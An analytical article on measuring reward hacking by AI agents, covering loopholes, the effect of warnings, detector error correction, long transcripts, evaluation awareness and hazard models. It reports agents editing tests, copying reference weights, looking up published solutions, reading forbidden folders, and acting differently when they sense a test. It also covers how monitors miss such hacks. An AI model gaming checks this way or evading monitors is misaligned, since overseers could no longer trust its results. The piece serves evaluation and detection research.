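The 18% in *Terminal Wrench* is also only a rough guide to opportunities to hack. An agent that hasn't been told to cheat may never notice a loophole found by a determined search, and the search may have missed some. Even on hackable tasks with a prompt asking for hacks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task legitimately in 42% of its runs, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

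Hacking rates also depend on how easy the loophole is to find. In another Wordle experiment, Roth and colleagues placed the solution file at six levels of difficulty, from a location given in the prompt to an encrypted file hidden among decoys. Two of the five models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, hacked in every run when the prompt gave the file's location and never when they had to look for it.

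The type of loophole can affect the rate even more. Efroni compared four models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Opportunity to hack | Hack rates of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| EvilGenie | Visible, editable test files | At most 2% |
| Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, no warning | Planted folder with the solution and tests | 22.7% to 44.9% |
| ImpossibleBench | Tests that contradict the task description | 78% to 100% |

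No adjustment for run length could plausibly reconcile these results. The ranking also changes, since GLM-5.2 hacked most often of the four models in the tasks with the planted folder and least often on ImpossibleBench.

Evaluators also repair loopholes over time. Efroni built on version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, in which the maintainers had revised 28 of the 89 tasks after a community review. An agent's hack rate could fall from one version to the next just because some loopholes are gone.

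### What the instructions change

METR believes that its harness prompts and the exact wording of its tasks can affect how often a model cheats. A small experiment with o3 shows that this effect can be strong. In a one-week project published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, a participant tried to replicate METR's earlier finding that o3 often hacked on RE-Bench. The task was to speed up a script that trains a language model while leaving the resulting weights almost unchanged. An agent can cheat by copying the reference weights and skipping the training.

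o3 hacked in all 10 runs with the original instructions. Adding a sentence that told it to train its own model and not copy the reference made no real difference. The participant then tried a more situational instruction: "Any attempt on cheating will result in disqualification." With that line at the end of the prompt, o3 hacked in 3 of 10 runs.

A difference this large would rarely arise by chance, even with so few runs. But the experiment used only one model, one task and one language-model judge. It's also unclear why a threat worked when a clearer rule didn't. The participant suspects that o3 saw the task as a competition and calls the effect brittle.

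The original 10 out of 10 also can't be converted into a rate per hour, because the formula would take the logarithm of zero and give an infinite hazard. The result only supports a lower bound on the per-run rate of about 69%, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. That corresponds to a total hazard of about 1.2 over the run.

Efroni's experiment is much larger. Five models attempted all 89 tasks under five sets of instructions, which gave progressively more information about the planted loophole:

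| Model | No warning | "Avoid any vulnerability" | "Avoid any information leak" | Solution and test files forbidden | Planted folder forbidden by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

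(The quoted headings paraphrase longer instructions.) The vaguest warning roughly halved the hacking rate for four of the models, but Gemini hacked more often with it than without it. In one such run, Gemini considered what "hacking vulnerability" might mean and decided that applying the reference solution was legitimate problem-solving. The most explicit instruction told GLM-5.2 not to read the folder's contents. It had already run the scripts inside, and reasoned that this might be allowed because the instruction mentioned only reading.

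The column without a warning may include agents that were just exploring when they opened a folder, since nobody had told them to avoid it. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 said in its final report that it had read the tests, and offered to redo the work without them. This counts as a hack because the designer didn't intend the task to be solved that way, but it is less worrying than reading the tests after being explicitly told not to.

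Rules against cheating also reduced hacking in the game experiments by Roth and colleagues, but didn't eliminate it. Telling the models that they would be punished or replaced for losing had little effect, though Claude and Gemini hacked somewhat less. In Cursor's audit, by contrast, telling a model to work without stopping made hacking attempts more frequent. Pressure to succeed doesn't seem to have a consistent effect across models and tasks.

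No standard factor converts a rate measured without a warning into one measured with a warning. The vaguest warning divided Sol's rate by 2.2 and Opus 5's by 1.8, but multiplied Gemini's by about 1.25. Comparing rates measured under different instructions can even reverse a ranking. Sol's 15.9% with that warning is lower than Kimi K3's 22.7% without one, but Kimi had the lower rate when both received the same instruction, except where neither hacked.

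## How much reward hacking the detectors miss or wrongly flag

Two evaluators who give the same agent the same tasks and instructions can report different rates because their detectors differ. Missed hacks make the published rate too low, and honest runs flagged as hacks make it too high. Converting the result to a rate per step or per hour does not remove either error, and long runs can make either one worse.

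### Correcting an observed rate

A detector's sensitivity is the share of runs with a hack that it catches, and its specificity is the share of clean runs that it leaves unflagged. A detector with 60% sensitivity and 99% specificity catches six out of ten runs with a hack and wrongly flags one clean run in a hundred.

The flagged runs are therefore a mixture of caught hacks and false alarms. The derivation in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from that mixture:

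observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose a judge with 60% sensitivity flags 20 of 1,000 runs, an observed rate of 2%. The true rate depends heavily on the specificity:

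| Specificity | Hacks among the 20 flagged runs | False alarms among them | Estimated runs with a hack | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| 99% | 10 | 10 | 17 | 1.7% |
| 100% | 20 | 0 | 33 | 3.3% |

The last row applies if the 20 runs are what remains after people have read the flagged transcripts and thrown out every false alarm.

A one-percentage-point difference in specificity changes the estimated number of runs with a hack from 17 to zero. When hacks are rare, almost all runs are clean, so even a very low false-alarm rate can produce as many flags as the hacks do. If the observed rate is below the false-alarm rate, the correction formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to AI-written peer reviews, sets negative estimates to zero. A zero obtained this way means that the detector is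 too noisy to show whether any hacking occurred.

The correction can also be very small. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 26.1% of add-on "skills" for AI agents as having security flaws. On a checked sample, it caught 52 of 63 flawed skills and cleared 129 of 137 safe ones. The corrected rate is 26.5%, because the misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. But if the detector had flagged only 2% of the skills, the corrected rate would be zero, since it wrongly flags 5.8% of safe ones.

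Measuring specificity precisely enough for rare hacks takes many clean runs. If an evaluator checks 100 clean runs and finds one false alarm, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from almost zero to about 5%, which covers every row of the table. Reading the 20 flagged transcripts takes much less work, and the evaluator then only has to divide the confirmed rate by the sensitivity.

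Gabor and colleagues report that METR found reward hacking in 18 of 789 GPT-5 runs (2.3%), and that its judge had a false-alarm rate of 4.6% and missed 16.7% of hacks. At that false-alarm rate, the judge would have wrongly flagged about 35 clean runs, so the 18 are almost certainly the cases that remained after human review. Dividing 18 by 0.833 to correct for missed hacks gives about 22 runs, or 2.7%.

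If the same detector checks two models, raises no false alarms, and catches the same share of each model's hacks, both measured rates are too low by the same factor and their ratio is correct. False alarms distort the ratio. With 60% sensitivity and 99% specificity, observed rates of 2% and 4% correspond to true rates of 1.7% and 5.1%, so the second model hacks three times as often as the first, although its observed rate is only twice as high.

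### Detectors too weak to correct for

The correction formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected rate becomes unstable when this quantity is small. For a judge with 30% sensitivity and 80% specificity, it is 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate.

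The gap between the share of hacks a detector flags and the share of honest runs it flags can even be negative. Zheng and colleagues asked a language model to spot reward hacking from the task description, the agent's transcript and the outcome of the run, but withheld the records of what had happened on the machine and how the grader had arrived at the score. The model missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. With a detector like this, the flagged share would fall as hacking became more common, from 62.5% if no run contained a hack to 35% if every run did. The correction formula still produces a number, but nobody should rely on it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a transcript alone doesn't contain enough information for reliable detection.

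When a detector is weak, the true rate of reward hacking can also be much higher than the observed rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) compared the judge for a commercial food-ordering agent with people who had read every transcript, and the judge caught only about a fifth of the real problems. If a judge this weak found no hacks in 300 coding runs, that result would be compatible with an underlying flagged rate of up to about 1%, and so with a true rate of up to about 5%.

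Published accuracy scores often can't be used in the formula. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested judges on 517 synthetic coding transcripts that software engineers had checked. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 63%. That score is a macro F1, not sensitivity. The F1 for hacked runs combines the share of hacks caught with the share of flags that are correct, and macro F1 averages it with the equivalent score for clean runs. Different pairs of sensitivity and specificity can produce the same macro F1.

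GPT-5.2 scored 63% when it could compare several transcripts at once, but 45% when it judged them one at a time. The judges also did better when more of the transcripts in a batch were honest. This is a problem for the correction, which treats sensitivity as a fixed property of the detector. About half of the 517 transcripts contain a hack, so a sensitivity measured on them might not hold for a suite where 2% of runs contain one.

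### How run length changes the errors

Suppose a judge checks every step and wrongly flags one in 10,000. By the formula for a clean run, it would wrongly flag 0.5% of clean 50-step runs and 18% of clean 2,000-step runs. An agent that never hacks would appear to hack 36 times as often on the longer tasks.

An evaluator who measured specificity only on short runs would not notice. In this example, 2% of runs contain a hack at both lengths and the judge catches 60% of them (all assumed figures):

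| | 50-step runs | 2,000-step runs |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 2% | 2% |
| Clean runs wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 18% |
| Observed rate | 1.7% | 19% |
| Corrected with the specificity for 50-step runs | 2% | 31% |
| Corrected with the specificity for that length | 2% | 2% |

The correction makes the estimate for the long runs worse, from 19% to 31%, because it uses the wrong specificity.

If the judge's false alarms are independent from step to step, a simpler remedy is to convert the observed rate to a hazard per step and then subtract 0.0001, the amount false alarms add at any run length. For example, if the judge flags 20% of 2,000-step runs, the summed hazard over a run is 0.223. False alarms account for 0.200 of it, and the remaining 0.023 corresponds to hacks caught in about 2.3% of runs.

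Judges that read a whole transcript at once are less predictable. *Paranoid Monitors* tested them on a simulated bank-transfer task with artificially lengthened transcripts. In transcripts of more than 30,000 tokens, the judges on average rated harmless runs as more suspicious than malicious ones.

Judges can also miss more reward hacking in long transcripts, which lowers the reported rate. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited AI agents on hacking exercises for the security company Dreadnode. Their judge did well on short transcripts but caught less in those of over 100 messages, and the average transcript had about 111. Cheating could start at any stage of a run, but it started less often in the final quarter. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked honestly for more than 200 messages before it searched the web for a published solution. The team therefore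 added a program that scans every transcript for suspicious commands and searches, such as a search of the whole file system for the answer. Similarly, the judge in *Catching One in Five* caught fewer problems the more a reader had to connect different turns of the conversation to see them.

If the judge's sensitivity falls as runs get longer, it can hide a real increase in hacking. In an invented example, an agent hacks in 5% of short runs and 10% of long ones, and the judge catches 90% of the hacks in short runs but only 45% in long ones. The observed rate is 4.5% for both, so length appears to make no difference.

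The effect of transcript length on accuracy varies between judges, so an evaluator can't rely on one general figure. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on artificial agent transcripts of 2 to 64 turns. Average accuracy declined smoothly with length, but no individual monitor followed that pattern. Two were nearly perfect on short sessions and barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted the drop.

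Evaluators therefore need to validate a detector in each length band, on runs where they know whether the agent hacked the reward. Planted loopholes like Efroni's help measure sensitivity, because a program records when an agent uses one. If an evaluator has checked a detector only on 50-step runs, they should report its counts for 2,000-step runs uncorrected and with a warning.

### ImpossibleBench and hacks known by design

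Measuring a detector's sensitivity requires runs that definitely contain hacks. *ImpossibleBench* produces them by taking tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of contest-style problems, and SWE-bench Verified, and using a language model to make the tests contradict the instructions. In the "one-off" version, a test expects a wrong value, for instance 3 where the description implies 2. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require two different results for the same input. The agent is told to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so any run that passes must have broken the rules.

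GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Its pass rate also depended heavily on the prompt, falling on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under one that told it to stop and point out any flawed test. Letting agents stop and ask for human help lowered the pass rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3.

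The developers then gave the passing transcripts to two judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Both caught 86% to 89% of the hacks on the small LiveCodeBench problems. On SWE-bench, where the agent works across many files, Sonnet caught 42% to 50% and Opus caught 57% to 65%. In one missed case, an agent had to replace outdated settings in a database tool. It kept giving the old settings priority, as the altered test required, and the judge accepted its explanation that this was for backward compatibility.

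AISI checked its monitor against cheating examples that staff had found by hand, but doesn't report the miss rate. If the monitor caught 89% of attempts and raised no false alarms, GPT-5.4's true rate would be about 16%, compared with the published 14.1%. If it caught 42%, the true rate would be about 34%. These sensitivities were measured on different tasks, so the range is only an illustration.

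A detector's sensitivity can also differ between models. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models hacked mainly by editing the tests (over 79% of cases), while GPT-5 and o3 spread their hacks over four methods. A detector that detects edited tests well but special-casing poorly would make the Claude models look worse by comparison.

As Gabor and colleagues point out, the design misses hacks that fail, because it counts only runs that pass. It also counts agents as hacking when they correct an obviously wrong test, which breaks the instructions but might be what a real user wants. The developers tested the altered SWE-bench tasks against the original solutions and removed up to 8.8% of the tasks as faulty. They had no standard solutions for LiveCodeBench, so a few of the passes on that benchmark could be honest.

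Difficulty also seems to have a different effect on impossible tasks. Agents hacked more often on the impossible versions of easy tasks, whereas Efroni, like Roth and colleagues, found more hacking on harder tasks. A rate per step would mean little for impossible tasks, because an honest agent can't finish them and the length of a clean run depends largely on the turn limit.

### Three detectors on EvilGenie

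Solvable tasks have no list of true hacks to check a detector against, so Gabor and colleagues compared three detectors on EvilGenie, and people reviewed the runs that at least one detector flagged. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI each attempted 154 contest problems. For nine of the problems, the tests reject some correct answers, so hacking is sometimes almost the only way to pass.

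The published breakdown adds up to 14 runs with confirmed reward hacking, nine of them on those nine problems. The detectors did very differently:

| Detector | Confirmed hacks caught | Other runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests (the solution passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones) | 7 of 14 | 7 |
| File-edit check (the agent changed or deleted a test file) | 1 of 14 | At least 5 |
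| GPT-5 as judge, Codex and Claude runs only | About 83% | About 1% of runs without a hack |

Held-out tests missed seven hacks. Four passed the held-out tests, and three were too clumsy to pass even the visible ones. The held-out tests also wrongly flagged seven other solutions. Four were honest attempts that were too slow or overlooked an unusual case, and three used a kind of fixed guess that the benchmark classes as misaligned but not as reward hacking.

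The file-edit check caught one hack, a Gemini run that changed the testing script. The false alarms also came from Gemini, which sometimes deleted the script after passing, apparently to tidy up.

The judge did best, and its only error on the ordinary problems was one false alarm. But it read only the problem and the final program, so it could not have seen an edited test file. Gabor and colleagues also suspect that contest problems are easier to judge than large codebases, which fits the results from *ImpossibleBench*.

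All of these sensitivities are probably too high. The reviewers only spot-checked unflagged runs, so a hack that every detector missed is unlikely to be among the 14. Asking the agents whether they had cheated would not have reliably revealed the missed hacks, since AISI found that models often did not admit to cheating.

### Estimating what both detectors missed

The overlap between two detectors gives a rough estimate of the hacks that neither found. Suppose one detector finds 40 hacks and another finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. (People have removed the false alarms.) The second detector found 20 of the first one's 40, so its sensitivity appears to be about 50%. If its 30 hacks are half of the total, the total is 60:

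estimated total = hacks found by the first × hacks found by the second / hacks found by both

Together the two detectors found 50 different hacks, and they probably both missed about ten more. This estimate is based on how many hacks both detectors found, just as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

The method assumes that the detectors miss hacks independently of each other, which is rarely true. When they tend to miss the same hacks, the estimate is too low. Suppose there are 100 hacks, 60 obvious and 40 subtle. The first detector catches two thirds of the obvious ones, the second catches half, and neither catches any of the subtle ones. They will find 40 and 30 hacks, with 20 in common, and the estimate will be 60 instead of 100.

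Two language models judging the same transcript are likely to make some of the same mistakes. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judge the runs. The judges agreed on 93.6% of them. People then labeled a small set of runs, mostly chosen for their difficulty. The judges agreed on 23 of these, but their shared verdict matched the human label on only 18. Because the sample was deliberately hard, its shared-error rate of about a fifth doesn't apply to all runs, but it does show that agreement between judges is poor evidence that they are right.

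Using detectors that each specialize in a different kind of hack can cause the opposite problem, making the estimate too high or impossible to calculate. On EvilGenie, the held-out tests caught seven hacks and the file-edit check caught one, in a Gemini run. There was no overlap because the program in the Gemini run was correct and passed every test, so the formula would divide by zero.

Reading a random sample of unflagged runs avoids both problems, but the sample must be large. In the earlier example with 33 hacks and 20 caught, the other 13 are among 980 unflagged runs. A sample of 50, the number Thaman read, would include none of them about half the time. The two-detector estimate is still worth calculating when an evaluator has two reasonably different detectors. If the detectors probably miss many of the same hacks, the estimate is best read as a minimum.

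### Three audits of the same cyber benchmark

Published reward-hacking rates differ widely across three audits of Cybench, a benchmark of 40 exercises from hacking competitions. Solutions to many of the exercises are online.

Hamin and Edelman report that in 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs, an agent succeeded by finding the answer on the internet. For CVE-Bench, another security benchmark, they report a 4.8% rate of successful cheating. They give both figures as lower bounds. On SWE-bench Verified, the rates are 0.1% for looking up newer code and 0.2% for gaming the tests. These are averages over models. All five cases of test gaming that CAISI found were in o4-mini's 498 runs, so that model's rate was 1%.

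Kouremetis and colleagues report that the Meerkat study (Stein, Brown and colleagues, April 2026) found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4%). In their own experiment, they ran 22 models on 23 Cybench tasks under each of three prompts, or 1,518 runs in total. When the prompt gave no instruction about cheating, 78 of 210 successful runs (37.1%) involved it.

| Audit | What counts | Total | Rate |
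|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Success by finding the answer online | All logs | 0.3% |
| Meerkat | Success by finding a published solution or overwriting tests | 464 successes | 3.4% |
| Dreadnode, no warning | Success with any sign of cheating | 210 successes | 37.1% |
| Dreadnode, no warning | Success with any sign of cheating | 506 runs | 15.4% |
| Dreadnode, no warning | Any attempt to cheat | 506 runs | 33.0% |

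Part of the gap comes from using different denominators. Dreadnode's 37.1% is a share of successful runs. As a share of all runs, which is what CAISI reports, it falls to 15.4%. Meerkat's rate is also a share of successful runs, so it is comparable with Dreadnode's 37.1%, which is about 11 times as high.

Dreadnode used only the 23 medium-difficulty tasks from the 40 that CAISI ran. The other 17 might produce less cheating, but even if they produced none, there would be 78 cheated passes in 880 runs instead of 506, a rate of 8.9%, which is about 30 times CAISI's.

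Different definitions explain some of the rest. Dreadnode's judge counts a web search for a solution as cheating even if it returns nothing, so an agent that searches in vain and then solves the task itself gets a cheated pass. CAISI would not count it as one. CAISI does list guessing the secret string as an attempted cheat, while Dreadnode's instructions to its judge exempt guesses. Every model CAISI checked for this guessed at least once, always without success.

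The wide definition can't account for the whole gap, though. Of the 78 cheated passes, 40 came from five tasks that no agent passed honestly without a warning. In most of those runs, the cheating presumably produced the success, as CAISI's definition requires. Dividing only these 40 by the 880 runs gives 4.5%, or 15 times CAISI's rate.

The audits also covered different sets of models. CAISI's logs include systems as old as GPT-4o, but its four cases came from newer ones, three from GPT-5 and one from o3. Dreadnode tested mostly 2026 models, and 21 of the 22 cheated. DeepSeek-R1-0528 is the only model that clearly appears in both audits, and neither found it cheating. This is only weak evidence that the models matter more than the detectors, because a model that never cheats can't be used to compare how well detectors catch cheating.

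Agents in both audits could reach the internet, but CAISI's had to write their own commands, while Dreadnode's had a ready-made search tool. Of the 167 Dreadnode runs with cheating and no warning, 161 involved the web. Only 15 involved probing the agent's own machine for the answer. Without internet access, the 33.0% rate would therefore have been about 3%, assuming the agents otherwise behaved the same.

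Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that instructions against cheating may have held down the rates in earlier audits. This doesn't explain CAISI's result, because its Cybench prompt, as CAISI acknowledges, didn't forbid looking up answers. Newer models with easier web access probably account for much of the remaining difference in rates. CAISI also warns that its detector may have missed cases. Nobody can separate these effects without running both detectors on the same transcripts.

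Warnings did greatly reduce cheating in Dreadnode's own tests. The share of runs with a cheating attempt fell from 33.0% without a warning to 18.6% with a simple instruction to solve the task legitimately, and to 8.5% with the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. The share of passes that involved cheating fell from 37.1% to 5.9%. Claude Opus 4.8 went from trying to cheat on 65% of tasks to none. Each model ran each task only once per prompt, so differences of four tasks or fewer for a single model could be due to chance.

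Runs with web cheating fell from 161 to 25, while runs in which the agent probed its own machine rose from 15 to 20. If Dreadnode's detector catches web searches more reliably than brief looks through the file system, cheating fell somewhat less than reported.

### When the agent knows it is being tested

Dreadnode's strictest prompt also told the agent that it was in a monitored evaluation. An agent that behaves well for that reason might not do so in ordinary work, where it gets no such notice. Even a perfect detector could not measure that difference from the evaluation runs alone.

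Recent models often recognize tests without being told. Anthropic has looked for this in its automated audits, using tools that read a model's internal state. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But Anthropic said little about whether this made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much. The audits covered behavior in general, so the 43% can't be used to correct a hack rate.

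Reading transcripts won't reveal most evaluation awareness. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions. An evaluator who dropped every run in which the model mentioned a test would still keep most of the runs in which it recognized the test.

A model that thinks it is being tested may hack less because it believes someone is watching, or more because it reasons that nothing in a test is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during an evaluation. In replays, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said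 that doing so would harm real people. The investigators advise evaluators to treat such behavior as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that the situation is simulated.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent recognizes 40% of its test runs as tests and behaves in ordinary use as it does in the other 60%. If it hacks in 1% of the runs it recognizes and 5% of the others, its hacking rate is 3.4% in testing and 5% in ordinary use. If those two rates are reversed, so that it hacks in 5% of the runs it recognizes and 1% of the others, its hacking rate is 2.6% in testing and 1% in ordinary use. An evaluator who doesn't know which case applies can't correct the test rate.

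Researchers can reduce the problem by studying real work, which is partly why *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used real coding sessions. But real sessions rarely have hidden tests or planted loopholes, so it is harder to measure how many hacks the detector misses.

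## Whether a converted rate holds for longer runs

A rate corrected for missed hacks and false alarms still comes from runs of limited length. Thaman stopped runs after 15 minutes, and even SWE-Marathon's limits were ten hours or less, while a company may want to leave an agent working for a week. The formula *p* = 1 − e^(−λ*T*) gives a value of *p* for any *T*, but a λ measured on short runs may not hold for longer ones.

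A converted rate holds for longer runs only if each further hour carries the same risk as the hours already measured. Short runs contain no direct evidence about later hours, so this assumption needs other support.

### Ord's half-life model of failure

The nearest precedent is a model of how agents fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, took METR's results on tasks of different lengths and proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time. Its success rate then halves at regular intervals, like the activity of a radioactive sample, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life:

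chance of success = 0.5^(human time / half-life)

An agent with a half-life of one day's work has a 50% chance of completing one day's work and a 25% chance of completing two days' work, because doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

Ord reasons that a long task consists of many subtasks and the agent must get every one right, so the chances of success multiply. The result is the same whether an hour's work is treated as one task or as six ten-minute ones. If the model is right, agents probably seldom recover from earlier mistakes.

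If the hazard is constant, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 32%, of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, that is 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered within the margin of error. The exponential curve, which has one parameter, fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own two-parameter curve. Ord didn't claim that the hazard was exactly constant, and he left open whether the pattern would hold for other kinds of task.

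People succeeded on long tasks more often than a constant hazard implies. Their success rate was about 50% at 1.5 hours, which would mean about 6% at 12 hours, but it was above 20%. People may be better than agents at correcting their errors. The pooled curve also mixes people of different ability, which alone would make success fall more slowly.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption that the hazard is constant. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which the summed hazard grows in proportion to *T*^*k* instead of *T*. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, falls during the task if *k* is lower, and rises if it is higher. Every model had a *k* below 1, typically about 0.6, and the value for people was about 0.37.

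The difference is large far from the horizon. On a task ten times as long as its horizon, an agent has a 0.1% chance of success if the hazard is constant and a 6% chance if *k* is 0.6. The curve is also uncertain for tasks much shorter than the horizon. The Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, but the task length at which an agent is 99% reliable is one-twentieth as long on the Weibull curve as on METR's. Hack rates are often only a few percent, so the equivalent curve for hacking would be least certain in the range readers need.

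### Falling hazards and mixed tasks

The hazard can fall in the combined data even if it is constant on each task. Ord noted in 2025 that some tasks are probably easier per minute than others. Agents fail the hard ones first, so the runs that remain are mostly on easy tasks, which lowers the average hazard.

Zhao (2026; not the lead author of SpecBench) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that if the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards could produce METR's type of curve. Even a hazard that rises within every task could produce the same curve. Measuring the curve more precisely wouldn't distinguish these cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is almost exactly on the boundary, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes.

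Repeated runs of the same task do help. As Zhao notes, Nguyen and Fithian's 2026 analysis of METR's data found that an agent's runs on a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, whereas independent runs would have agreed in about 60%, so tasks evidently differ a great deal. Zhao also describes an anonymous paper that used repeated runs to allow for these differences and found that the hazard rises within tasks, assuming that longer tasks aren't inherently harder. Within 18 months, analyses of largely the same kind of data have therefore supported a constant, a falling and a rising hazard.

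All of these readings also assume that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as risky as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step multiplies the previous result by one listed number and adds another. Qwen3-8B ran 100 chains eight times at each of two lengths. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step chain. Accuracy on the shared steps was also lower in the longer chain in three further experiments, one with a different model. Much of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

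### Why hacking need not behave like failure

Ord multiplies the chances of success on each subtask because an agent can fail at any of them. But a successful hack requires both a loophole and an agent that will use it, so if a task has no loophole, the agent can't successfully hack it however long it works.

The loopholes in existing tests also tend to be there from the beginning. Zheng and colleagues looked for what made each hack possible. They couldn't classify 43% of the cases, but in the rest it was a property of the task as packaged, most often something that the scoring relied on and the agent could change. More time helps an agent find such a weakness but doesn't create one. This makes it more likely that the hazard eventually falls, as the agents that would exploit the weakness do so.

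But searching for a hack can make the hazard rise at first, as it did for the three models that often needed several games of Wordle to find the hidden solution. A one-game test would have underestimated their risk over a long sequence. Roth and colleagues also tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 in those ten-game sequences, and neither ever hacked.

Hacking can also be a response to failure. An agent may work honestly while it is making progress and look for a shortcut only when it gets stuck, which would put most of the risk late in the run. Or it may decide early that the job is too large, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did about 25 steps into rebuilding Kubernetes. An agent is much less likely to decide this in the first 25 steps of a small job, so for hacking too, the start of a long task may differ from a short task.

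### When only some tasks have a loophole

Suppose 10% of tasks have a loophole that the agent will use at a rate of 0.5 per hour, and the other 90% have none. (*Terminal Wrench* found loopholes in about 18% of the tasks it searched.) In one-hour runs, the agent hacks 39% of the vulnerable tasks, or 3.9% of all tasks. The formula converts this to a hazard of 0.040 per hour and predicts that 80% of 40-hour runs will contain a hack. The true figure is 10%, because the agent can't hack the other tasks however long it works.

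| Run length | True per-run rate | Prediction from one-hour runs | Hazard per hour among runs still clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.9% | 3.9% | 0.032 |
| 2 hours | 6.3% | 7.7% | 0.020 |
| 4 hours | 8.6% | 14.8% | 0.007 |
| 8 hours | 9.8% | 27.5% | 0.001 |
| 40 hours | 10.0% | 80% | Practically zero |

Out of 1,000 runs, 100 have a loophole, and the agent hacks these at a constant hazard of 0.5 per hour. It hacks 39 in the first hour and 24 in the second, and after eight hours only about two remain unhacked. The average hazard across clean runs falls over time because almost all the runs still clean have no loophole.

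An evaluator who tested only slightly longer runs could easily miss the gap between the true rate and the prediction. At two hours the gap is 1.4 percentage points, which chance could explain even with 1,000 runs at each length.

Running each task more than once is a better check. Suppose the evaluator gives the agent two one-hour runs on each of 1,000 tasks. The agent would hack in both runs on one or two tasks if every task had a hazard of 0.040, but on about 15 tasks in the mixed suite.

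Repeated runs can replace the formula if the hazard is constant within each task, because five separate eight-hour runs then give the agent the same chance to hack as one 40-hour run. The share of *tasks* hacked at least once in five eight-hour runs therefore estimates the share of 40-hour *runs* with a hack. This is Zhao's result for repeated successes, applied to clean runs. In the example, this method gives the correct figure, 10%, while applying the formula to the eight-hour rate gives 40%. The method requires runs that are independent apart from the shared task, and enough different tasks to represent the work.

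The constant-hazard prediction of 80% can still be correct, though. Suppose the 40-hour job consists of 40 separate one-hour pieces, each with its own tests and an independent 10% chance of a loophole. If each piece has a 96.1% chance of no hack, the chance of at least one hack is 1 − 0.961^40, or 80%. The prediction's accuracy therefore depends on whether a longer job brings new loopholes or just more time with the old ones. A week spent clearing a queue of unrelated bug reports tends to bring new loopholes, while a week spent optimizing one program against one test suite mostly gives the agent more time with the old ones.

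### Chains of subtasks in the Reward Hacking Benchmark

Thaman deliberately varied task length in the Reward Hacking Benchmark, which tested 13 models on four kinds of work, each divided into six subtasks. In one kind, the agent cleans event logs, checks the cleaned data, extracts features, trains a model, evaluates it and tests it on corrupted data. The agent gets the subtasks either separately or in chains of up to seven, in which later subtasks depend on the results of earlier ones.

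Overall hack rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture as R1-Zero but was trained with much less reinforcement learning, hacked in 0.6% of runs.

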